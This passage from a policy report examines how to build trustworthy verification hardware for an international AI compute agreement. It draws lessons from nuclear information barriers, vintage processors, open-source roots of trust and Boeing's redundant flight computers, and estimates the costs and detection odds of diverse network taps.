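The alternative, according to Harack and colleagues, is to keep advanced chips out of the part of the system that the parties have to trust. The sealed room with its small instructors and untrusted executors does this, so only the small devices need to be checked.

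### What nuclear inspectors tried

Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem since the 1980s. Measuring a warhead's radiation can show that the warhead is genuine, but detailed measurements would also reveal secrets of its design. Researchers therefore developed the information barrier. NORSAR (2012) describes it as a device that takes data from a detector, compares them with agreed criteria and shows only whether the object passes.

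The country that owns the warhead has to be sure that the barrier leaks nothing, and the inspectors that it gives an accurate result. Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, told Princeton Engineering (2019) that the inspectors' worry is that a host country that builds the machine "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

Most information barriers were too complicated to settle these worries. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed the main prototypes. American scientists built one with five computers for a joint project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A successor ran Windows XP. Several prototypes contained proprietary parts that neither side could fully examine.

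The United Kingdom and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the British could share the work only if the device gave away no secrets. According to Kütt and Glaser, the first prototype detected cobalt-60, which stood in for the radioactive material in a weapon, and the second measured plutonium. Reistad, Syed and colleagues explain in *Investigating the method of UK* (2019) that the barrier looks for plutonium-239 and measures its ratio to plutonium-240. It uses a small 8-bit processor, and the partners published both the circuit diagrams and the software. The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative (2015) reported that work on the barrier had continued throughout the previous five years.

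The United Kingdom and Norway also rehearsed inspections. Norway played a nuclear state in June 2009 (United Kingdom-Norway Initiative, 2010), and the two countries swapped roles in 2010. In the second exercise, the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment. In return, it agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to a UK government presentation (2012).

In **random selection**, the host presents several supposedly identical copies of a device. The inspectors choose one to use and take others to their own laboratory, where they can dismantle them. They have to make this selection before any of the devices measures anything secret, because the host won't let a device leave after that.

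Suppose the host presents ten copies, and the inspectors use one and dismantle three. The host's best plan is to rig two of the ten. There is then a 13% chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and find nothing wrong with the three they dismantle, but a 53% chance that they find a rigged copy in the laboratory. Rigging more copies only makes discovery more likely. These odds assume that the laboratory can recognise a rigged copy, which is easier with an 8-bit processor than with an accelerator.

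Random selection depends on all the copies being the same. American guidance for this equipment recommended using identical components throughout and, where practical, buying the critical chips from a single production lot. Nuclear inspectors therefore gave up design diversity to make inspection easier. An AI agreement that adopted their method would also give up that diversity.

Very little of this work reached a treaty. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed only simple neutron counters (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*). Inspectors used them mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. They checked that the counters responded to a test source but did little to test the software inside. If the inspectors supplied the equipment, the host received it 30 days in advance and could spend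 eight hours examining and partly dismantling it.

Harack and colleagues give the more encouraging example of the 1987 INF Treaty, which succeeded partly because engineers had developed equipment that could confirm which missiles were leaving a Soviet factory. The engineers had begun this work years before the treaty was signed. But their equipment only had to tell one kind of missile from another, which is much simpler than handling secret information about a warhead.

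In 2019, Kütt and Glaser could find no information barrier that satisfied both a host and an inspector, despite about thirty years of research on such devices. Five years later, Vavrek and colleagues still called the inspectors' side of the problem unsolved. The AI proposals are more demanding, since some devices would have to work continuously in many data centres.

Vavrek and colleagues found a way to test a device without destroying it. Before handing it over, the inspectors run it through a secret, random sequence of settings and record the results. When they get it back, they repeat the sequence and look for differences larger than chance would explain. In a trial with a radiation detector, this exposed both kinds of tampering the team tried, including software that inflated the readings by 10% during the scheduled inspection.

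American inspectors could use the same test on a power meter that had spent a month in a Chinese data centre. The test covers the hardware, firmware and software together, and it works even with a noisy sensor. But it compares the meter only with its own earlier behaviour, so it can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start. It could also miss tampering that responds to a trigger outside the tested settings.

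### A processor from before the problem existed

Kütt and Glaser tried to avoid modern electronics. They built their information barrier from an Apple IIe, a 1980s home computer whose processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, and an accelerator has roughly ten million times as many.

"Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons" gives two reasons for using the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, in inspection devices. The chip is so simple that it has little capacity to run hidden functions, and nobody in the 1970s could have planned a backdoor for an inspection device that didn't yet exist. Manufacturers may have produced as many as ten billion 6502s, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its entire circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. An inspector could therefore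 compare a suspicious chip with a design that all sides already know.

The old computer sorted gamma rays into twelve energy bands and compared the totals with those of a reference object. It clearly distinguished a matching object from one with a slightly different source, based on 150 measurements of each. Each measurement took two to three minutes. The program fits into about 4,000 bytes. Glaser and colleagues have since published the twelve totals for a solid plutonium ball, though those for a real warhead would normally be secret.

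Using an old chip removes the need for a second supplier to guard against deliberate sabotage. The manufacturer of an old 6502 made it before either government had anything to gain from sabotaging it. The chip may still contain accidental mistakes, but people have had fifty years of use in which to find them.

Three weaknesses remain. An attacker could put a new chip into an old case, so Kütt and Glaser wanted to confirm a chip's age or examine it with X-rays. Factories still make the 6502, but a new batch ordered for a treaty would lack the protection that comes from age. The prototype's two purpose-built circuit cards, one to supply the detector with high voltage and one to digitize its signals, also lack that protection because they are newer.

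The argument doesn't apply well to older accelerators. Governments already had good reasons to spy on data centres in 2020, so even an NVIDIA A100 made that year, before most proposals for AI verification, could have been a target.

### Open-source roots of trust

If an old chip is too slow, a new one with a public design may be the next best choice. Two projects already offer designs for a root of trust.

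**OpenTitan** is a complete security chip, comparable to a secure element. Google launched the project in 2019 with several partners, and lowRISC, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, runs it. Its digital circuit designs and firmware are public. Nuvoton, which also makes trusted platform modules, began producing the first commercial chips in 2025, and Google planned to use them in Chromebook laptops and its data centres.

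**Caliptra** is a smaller block that companies build into their own processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022. It checks the first firmware a chip loads and holds the key the chip uses to sign its attestations. AMD said it would put Caliptra into products from 2026. Public designs like this are close to what Baker and colleagues want for AI chips. Their list of unsolved challenges includes developing thoroughly checked open-source security features and getting leading chipmakers to adopt them.

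Outside researchers have already found flaws in open chip designs. In 2022, a team simulated an attacker disturbing OpenTitan's encryption circuit while it was working. They found serious weaknesses and contributed fixes well before the chip went on sale. If the design had been closed, the manufacturer would have had to find the problem itself.

The Caliptra flaw is more worrying for verification. Caliptra's second version added digital signatures that should resist quantum computers. In 2025 Merve Karabulut and Reza Azarderakhsh showed that an attacker could recover the secret signing key by recording the circuit's power use 10,000 times. The attack requires physical access to the device, which the Prover has. Designers can correct a flaw like this in future chips, but chips already in a data centre may have to be replaced.

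Public review is helpful but unreliable. The two flaws that Quarkslab reported in the reference code for trusted platform modules had been publicly visible for years, and some companies that copied the code presumably assumed someone else had checked it.

An open design can also reduce diversity if competing suppliers adopt it. NVIDIA and AMD now have their own roots of trust, so a flaw in one company's probably doesn't affect the other's. If both adopt Caliptra, a mistake in the shared block could let a Prover forge attestations from either company's accelerators, and β for that kind of flaw would be close to 1.

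OpenTitan and Caliptra aren't fully independent of each other. They use different processor cores, but Google helped develop both, and Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits, including its random-number generator. A weakness in that generator could make the keys in both easier to guess. A Verifier who wanted two roots of trust would do better to pair either OpenTitan or Caliptra with an unrelated chip.

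In the earlier example, the Prover had a 20% chance of defeating each device and a 4% chance of defeating two fully independent ones. To make a single open device as secure as that pair, public review would have to eliminate four-fifths of the Prover's chance of defeating it. If the two devices were related and the Prover could defeat both 12% of the time, review would need to eliminate only two-fifths. Reviewers could probably manage this for a circuit of a few thousand transistors, but it is much less certain that they could for a security chip with its own processor, firmware and encryption.

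A public design also doesn't show whether a particular chip follows it. The foundry normally supplies the memory and analog circuits, and their details usually remain secret. Baker and colleagues add that a Verifier would have to confirm that an open root of trust controls the chip around it and is not a decoy. An inspector who dissected an accelerator and found a perfect copy of Caliptra would still have to trace its connections to the rest of the chip.

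### Which jobs a simple chip can do

In theory, the Apple IIe can handle up to about 20,000 radiation pulses per second. That would be plenty for a power meter that takes 1,000 readings per second. A similar processor could also compare two short verdicts and block them if they differ.

Network traffic is far too fast for a 6502 to process. Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap would receive around 100 gigabytes per second of traffic between servers. A 6502 carries out at most half a million instructions per second, so about 200,000 bytes would arrive during each instruction. The tap could save storage by keeping only a random sample, but it would still have to receive the signal at full speed.

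| Task | Simplest suitable hardware | Can inspectors check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a power meter | 1970s processor | Yes, down to single transistors |
| Comparing two short verdicts | 1970s processor or a few fixed circuits | Yes |
| Signing readings or verdicts | Microcontroller or secure element at 28 nm or above | Mostly, by dissecting samples |
| Hashing traffic on a slower link | FPGA at about 28 nm | Partly, and its configuration needs a separate check |
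| Hashing traffic between servers | Modern FPGA and optical transceivers | Only selected parts |
| Testing a model's code and data | Modern processor | Only selected parts |
| Re-running AI training | Modern accelerator | No, so another device has to check its results |
| Signing records from inside an accelerator | The accelerator's own process node | Only selected parts, with supervised manufacture |

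A root of trust inside an accelerator can't move to an old manufacturing process, because it is made in the same factory and on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator. Harack and colleagues expect any chip that inspectors can check after manufacture to perform worse than a leading chip, and the loss is likely to be greatest for accelerators and the hardware that connects them.

Chips between 28 and 90 nanometres are a useful compromise. They are fast enough to sign messages and run small programs, and inspectors can still find most changes to them. Chips of 40 nanometres or above seem preferable where speed allows, since the table of dissected chips shows that the blue team missed nothing at those sizes. Kütt and Glaser's first prototype used a 28-nanometre Xilinx chip that combines a processor with an FPGA, so a simple network tap could use something similar.

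FPGAs need a second kind of inspection, because dissection can show that the blank chip is trustworthy but not what configuration the buyer loads later. In that first prototype, the configuration file format was proprietary, though the rest of the software was open. A Verifier would want a format that both sides can read.

Simple chips also give buyers more suppliers to choose from, because many foundries besides TSMC can make them, usually at a lower price. The United States could order an open 40-nanometre design from GlobalFoundries while China ordered the same design from SMIC, and each could dissect samples of the other's chips. A dishonest foundry could then corrupt only the chips it made, though a mistake in the shared design would still affect both countries' devices.

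## How much diversity can a verification scheme afford?

Ordering one open 40-nanometre design from two foundries is a fairly cheap way to avoid depending on a single factory. Commissioning a second accelerator could cost ten times as much as all the other verification equipment in a large data centre. A Verifier with a fixed budget therefore needs to know what each kind of diversity costs and how many shared weaknesses it removes.

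### The price of another design

Accelerators are by far the most expensive. Industry experts told Reuters that designing a single version of a leading AI chip could cost up to $500 million, and that software and supporting hardware might double that (Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*). Sending a first design through a chip factory, called a tape-out, typically costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months (The Edge Malaysia's *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*). A serious design mistake can mean paying for another tape-out.

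Both estimates date from early 2025 and concern OpenAI's first chip, now called Jalapeño. OpenAI took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, partly because AI models sped up the work. Such a chip usually takes one and a half to two years, according to *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and arrive at about 16 months to tape-out. Deployment is due to begin in late 2026, so the whole project will have taken more than two years.

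A new accelerator also relies on many of the same suppliers as existing ones. TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process (TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*), and Shilov reports that Broadcom reuses its logic in different customers' chips. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't design the chip for training new models, so it would be a poor choice for repeating a Chinese training run.

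Tesla has done the opposite with its AI5 chip for self-driving systems, by taking one design to two foundries. Samsung reportedly completed the tape-out of its version in July 2026, several months after TSMC's (Wang 2026, *Tesla AI5 chip reportedly completes tape-out for Samsung's Texas fab*). Using two foundries protects against a dishonest or faulty foundry, but a mistake in Tesla's design could appear in both versions.

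Small chips are much cheaper. In widely quoted estimates from the late 2010s, the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that designing a chip cost an average of about $38 million at 40 nanometres and about $540 million at 5 nanometres. A simple security chip should cost less than the average, especially if it starts from an open design such as OpenTitan. A budget of $10 million to $40 million and one to two years seems reasonable, including testing.

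Using an FPGA avoids the tape-out because the chip already exists. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the parts for an FPGA-based tap cost less than $10,000 per unit. Stock exchanges already use similar devices to record trades, and Arista, LDA, Napatech and Neox all sell them. However, two of these brands may use the same FPGA. Cankaya's estimate uses an AMD chip as its example, so a second family of taps should probably use one from Altera.

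Sensors and cameras are even cheaper. A rack power meter or an ordinary network camera costs a few hundred dollars, and the Verifier could buy a second brand within weeks. Testing that brand for hidden functions could take longer and cost more than buying the devices.

| Purchase | Approximate cost | Time needed | What may stay shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accelerator | $500 million to $1 billion | More than two years | Foundry, memory, design tools, design partner |
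| Existing accelerator at a second foundry | Tens of millions for the tape-out, plus a new layout | About a year | Architecture and firmware |
| Small chip at 40 nm | $10–40 million | One to two years | Design tools |
| FPGA device | Under $10,000 each, plus development | Months | FPGA maker and its tools |
| Second brand of meter or camera | A few hundred dollars each, plus testing | Weeks to months | Measuring chip or image sensor |

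Certification adds to the cost of every row of the table, because each design needs its own evaluation and probably a new one after any major change. Infodas, a German company, sells an FPGA-based network card approved for German, EU and NATO secrets, but China is very unlikely to accept that approval as proof that the card is secure. Certified chips can also have flaws, as EUCLEAK showed in Infineon's, so certification can't replace a second design.

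Each design must be maintained for as long as the agreement lasts, which requires engineers who understand its firmware, a secure way to update it and a stock of spare parts. A second design roughly doubles this work, even if it covers only a few machines.

### What Boeing kept different

Boeing faced a similar choice when it designed the 777, its first airliner with electronic flight controls. The aircraft has three primary flight computers, each with three separate channels. In each computer, one channel uses an Intel 80486 processor, another a Motorola 68040 and the third an AMD 29050. A flaw in one company's processor would therefore affect only three of the nine channels.

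The processors run the same program, written in the language Ada. Each processor needs its own compiler to translate Ada into machine instructions, so Boeing also gained some protection against compiler mistakes. But a mistake in the Ada program itself would be present in all nine channels.

Boeing originally planned to use three separately written programs. Engineers on the project later explained that the programming teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. Boeing decided instead to concentrate on writing and checking one program well. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that Boeing lost less by this than it might seem.

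The three computers are also identical and come from one manufacturer, GEC-Marconi. Boeing put the different processors inside each computer instead of buying three kinds of computer, so an airline needs to stock only one kind of spare. A network tap could similarly combine FPGAs from two makers, although its assembler would still be a shared supplier.

Boeing also added much simpler backups. If all three computers fail, the pilots' commands can still reach the control surfaces through analog electronics, and cables mechanically connect the controls to a few surfaces. These backups have almost nothing in common with the digital computers. The closest equivalent in verification would be a very simple power meter that keeps working when every network tap has failed.

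A different computer on the 777 shows the risk of common software. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth, and the crew returned safely. The unit that measured the aircraft's movement had spare accelerometers, but they gave no protection because the fault was in the software that selected which ones to use. The error let the unit use data from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. Testing and certification had missed it.

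Boeing could spread the cost of the 777's three-processor design over more than 1,700 aircraft. But one of the processors, AMD's 29050, soon became obsolete because AMD stopped developing that processor family at about the time the 777 entered service in 1995. An AI agreement would have similar problems with spare parts, and might have far fewer sites over which to spread the cost.

### Why sampling lowers the bill

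A Verifier can afford expensive checks because it needs to make only a few of them. Let p be the share of the Prover's work that breaks the agreement and n the number of randomly chosen pieces the Verifier checks. If every check catches any violation it meets, then:

P(at least one detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the work breaks the agreement, 300 checks have a 95.1% chance of finding at least one violation. If none of the 300 finds a violation, the Verifier can rule out a violation rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. The Verifier needs 3,000 checks to rule out a rate above about 0.1% with the same confidence.

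The formula doesn't include the size of the data centre, so a site with a million accelerators needs no more checks than one with 10,000 if the Verifier cares about the percentage of work that breaks the rules. If it cares about the absolute amount, a larger site needs more checks. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, 1% of the work equals the output of 1,000 accelerators, and 0.1% that of 100. The parties would have to decide how much hidden work is enough to matter.

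Cankaya expects the sealed room to need as few as three racks of equipment, one for each set of devices, so adding a different design there is far cheaper than adding one throughout the data centre. Network taps benefit less from sampling because they have to record the evidence before the Verifier can choose a sample. If a flaw makes a tap ignore some traffic, the Verifier can't sample that traffic.

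The formula also assumes that every check works. Occasional random misses hardly matter. If each check has a 1% chance of missing a violation, the Verifier needs about 302 checks instead of 299 to have 95% confidence of detecting violations in 1% of the work. A weakness that the Prover knows about is much more serious, because it can make every check fail. The table shows the chance of detecting violations in 1% of the work, depending on how likely the Prover is to know of such a weakness.

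| Random checks | Prover has no such weakness | 5% chance that it has one | 20% chance that it has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 60% | 51% |
| 300 | 95% | 90% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 95% | 80% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 80% |

The Verifier gains almost nothing from making more than about 1,000 checks with the same device. Suppose it instead makes 300 checks on each of two unrelated devices, and the Prover has a 20% chance of defeating each one. The chance of detection is then 0.96 × 0.951, or about 91%, compared with 80% from 3,000 checks on one device, and it takes a fifth as many checks. Even if the devices were related and the Prover had a 12% chance of defeating both, the chance of detection would still be about 84%.

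Cankaya argues that a state that wants to stay undetected is easier to deter than an open attacker. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. But even an average detection chance of 80% doesn't deter a Prover that has found a weakness, because it knows that its own chance of detection is close to zero.

Cryptography might eventually replace some of this hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 300 proofs would take about 67 hours and 3,000 about four weeks. The Prover could use several accelerators at once, but larger models would take longer. Proving an accelerator's exact rounding also remains unsolved.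 The scheme would still need taps to tie each proof to work that really happened.

### A budget for 100,000 accelerators

Suppose the Chinese site has 100,000 accelerators that cost $50,000 each to install, or $5 billion in total. Cankaya expects that governments and companies would accept verification equipment costing less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The earlier paper on taps set the upper limit at 5%. At 1%, the verification budget for the whole site would be $50 million. If the site is divided into 391 pods of 256 accelerators, that is about $128,000 per pod.

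Taps at the edge of the site would be very cheap. For a data centre with 200,000 accelerators, Cankaya estimated a hardware cost of $885,000, which covers about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers. That hardware could handle 100 times the traffic that users' requests to the AI models would create. Tapping every pod costs more but makes it harder for pods to cooperate on an undeclared training run.

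The next table shows the estimated five-year cost of one family of pod taps. The price per tap is Cankaya's upper estimate, and the other figures are assumptions. The development cost covers ten engineers for a year at $300,000 each, plus $2 million for outside testing and certification.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 391 taps at $10,000 | $3.9 million |
| 120 spare taps | $1.2 million |
| 40 taps for inspectors to dismantle | $0.4 million |
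| Installation and five years of upkeep | $2.0 million |
| Development, security testing and certification | $5.0 million |
| **Total** | **$12.5 million** |

The development estimate is low because it assumes a simple device built from off-the-shelf parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a suitable design that doesn't require a chip both countries trust. If development cost $20 million instead, one family would cost $27.5 million and two would exceed the budget.

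With the lower figure, three families would fit. The next table compares them, assuming the Prover has a 20% chance of defeating any one family. The last column also assumes a 5% chance that the Prover knows a weakness that all the families share.

| Tap families | Cost | Cost per pod | Left from $50 million | Prover defeats all, if unrelated | Prover defeats all, with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
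| One | $12.5 million | $32,000 | $37.5 million | 20% | 20% |
| Two | $25 million | $64,000 | $25 million | 4% | 7.4% |
| Three | $37.5 million | $96,000 | $12.5 million | 0.8% | 5.4% |

In the last column, adding a second family reduces the Prover's chance of success by 12.6 percentage points, at a cost of about $1 million per point. Adding a third reduces it by only two more points, at about $6 million per point, because the shared weakness remains, as in the beta-factor model. A third family is easier to justify as a way to settle disagreements between the first two, or as a replacement if one supplier closes.

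The budget also has to cover enclosures, sensors and jamming equipment, which prevent the Prover from sending data around the taps by radio or through power cables. A second family of taps would be of little use if the data bypassed both families. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that this equipment would cost less than 1% of the monitored cluster's cost, which could be up to another $50 million.

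Checking the training run would cost even more, because much of its traffic stays inside the data centre. Cankaya estimates that taps on the storage network would cost 0.3–0.5% of the cost of the site, and taps on the optical links between accelerators another 0.2–1.5%. At the low end, one family of both kinds of tap would cost $25 million, so two families would use the entire budget. Copper links would be harder to tap, because the work would need help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

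A 1% budget can therefore pay for diverse taps around the pods, but probably not inside them. Cankaya's upper limit of 5%, or $250 million, would cover both. The 1% target is a judgement about what companies and governments would accept, and they might accept more if the risk seemed serious enough.

### False alarms and spare parts

Investigating false alarms may cost more than buying the hardware. Suppose the Verifier makes 3,000 checks a week and one honest check in a thousand fails. That produces 156 false alarms a year. If each takes $20,000 of specialists' time to resolve, the total is about $3.1 million a year, or $15.6 million over five years, which is more than a family of taps costs.

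A second device that makes its own 3,000 checks would roughly double this cost if every alarm led to an investigation. The Verifier can avoid some of that cost by repeating a failed check before calling in specialists, but a repeatable rounding difference would fail again. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would cut the five-year bill for one device to about $156,000. It therefore makes sense to pay for exact replay before paying for a second device.

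Breakdowns can be expensive too. An active tap receives the traffic and sends it on, so the pod loses its connection if the tap fails. Cankaya estimates that a busy pod could earn $100,000 a day, ten times the price of the tap. If each tap fails once in 20 years on average, a site with 391 of them can expect about 20 failures a year. If each replacement takes half a day, the site would lose nearly $1 million a year in revenue. Using active taps from two families in series would double the loss.

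A passive tap only diverts some of the light from an optical fibre, so the pod stays connected if the tap's electronics fail. The Verifier could therefore use one active family, which can also remove hidden messages from the traffic, and make any others passive. But each split weakens the light, which limits how many passive taps a link can support.

Spare parts matter most when the second supplier is small, as it often will be if the Verifier avoids the market leaders. A pod with an active tap would lose $4.2 million if it had to wait six weeks for a replacement. About 98 taps would probably fail over five years, so the budget includes 120 spares from the start. They cost $1.2 million, less than the loss from one such wait, and protect against the supplier closing or discontinuing the product. But spares bought all at once may share an undiscovered flaw, and would all need the same update.

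### Which purchases remove the most shared weaknesses

A simple way to rank purchases is by the number of shared causes of failure each removes per million dollars. For example, a second secure element in each tap, from another maker and with its own library, removes two shared causes for about $1 million. A Prover would then have to defeat two signatures to forge a record, which would have protected against both flaws in Infineon's library. Almost all of the money would go on integration and testing, because the chips cost very little.

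The table compares six purchases. All the costs except the new accelerator's are assumptions. Each rack holds 32 accelerators and has one meter. The rival executor is one rack of another company's accelerators for the sealed room. The second instructor, a small device that controls the executor and compares results, would use a different processor and foundry from the first. TrustGuard, a similar gatekeeping device from Princeton that Cankaya cites, needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, so $5 million for the second instructor seems plausible.

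The base score treats every shared cause as equally likely to give the Prover a usable weakness. The other columns show what happens if flaws in code are five times as likely as flaws in chips and tools, if the reverse is true, or if ten similar sites share the development costs.

| Purchase | Cost | Shared causes removed | Base score | Code flaws likelier | Chip and tool flaws likelier | Ten sites share |
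|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second secure element in each tap | $1 million | Library, chip design | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 20 |
| Second brand of power meter | $2 million | Firmware, measuring chip | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Second instructor | $5 million | Firmware, processor design, foundry, tools | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Rival accelerator as executor | $4.6 million | Drivers, accelerator design | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
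| Second family of taps | $12.5 million | Configuration code, FPGA design, foundry, tools | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| New accelerator | $500 million | Firmware, accelerator design | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The second secure element ranks first under every assumption, and the new accelerator always ranks last by a wide margin. The order in between is less certain, partly because the score ignores how much damage each weakness could do. A flaw in a power meter disables an already imprecise check, while a flaw in the only instructor could let the Verifier accept a false result. If a meter weakness were only a fifth as harmful, the meter's base score would fall to 0.2, below the second family of taps.

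The rival executor's score in the table is probably also too high, because a faulty executor will usually cause a mismatch. A blind tap causes no mismatch, because the traffic it misses is never compared. So after the secure element and the second instructor, a second family of taps would be a better choice than the executor or the meters, despite its low score.

Suppose the defences against hidden transmissions cost $20 million and the sealed room's accelerators another $4.8 million. One family of taps and one instructor bring the total to $42.3 million. The secure element and the second instructor raise it to $48.3 million, just within the limit of 1% of the site's cost. A second family of taps would raise it to $60.8 million, or about 1.2%.

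If ten sites shared the development costs, each could have two families of taps, two instructors and the extra secure element for about $42 million, and could almost afford a third family. Sharing costs would probably do more for diversity than hard bargaining with suppliers. It would also put the same few designs at all ten sites, so a Prover who found a weakness in both families could use it everywhere.

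Experiments could soon replace some of these assumptions. Amodo, an engineering company, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes its results, including failures. Adding a second maker's tap to either project would show the actual cost of another design. At Lucid's site, the attackers could also test whether a method that defeats one tap works on the other.
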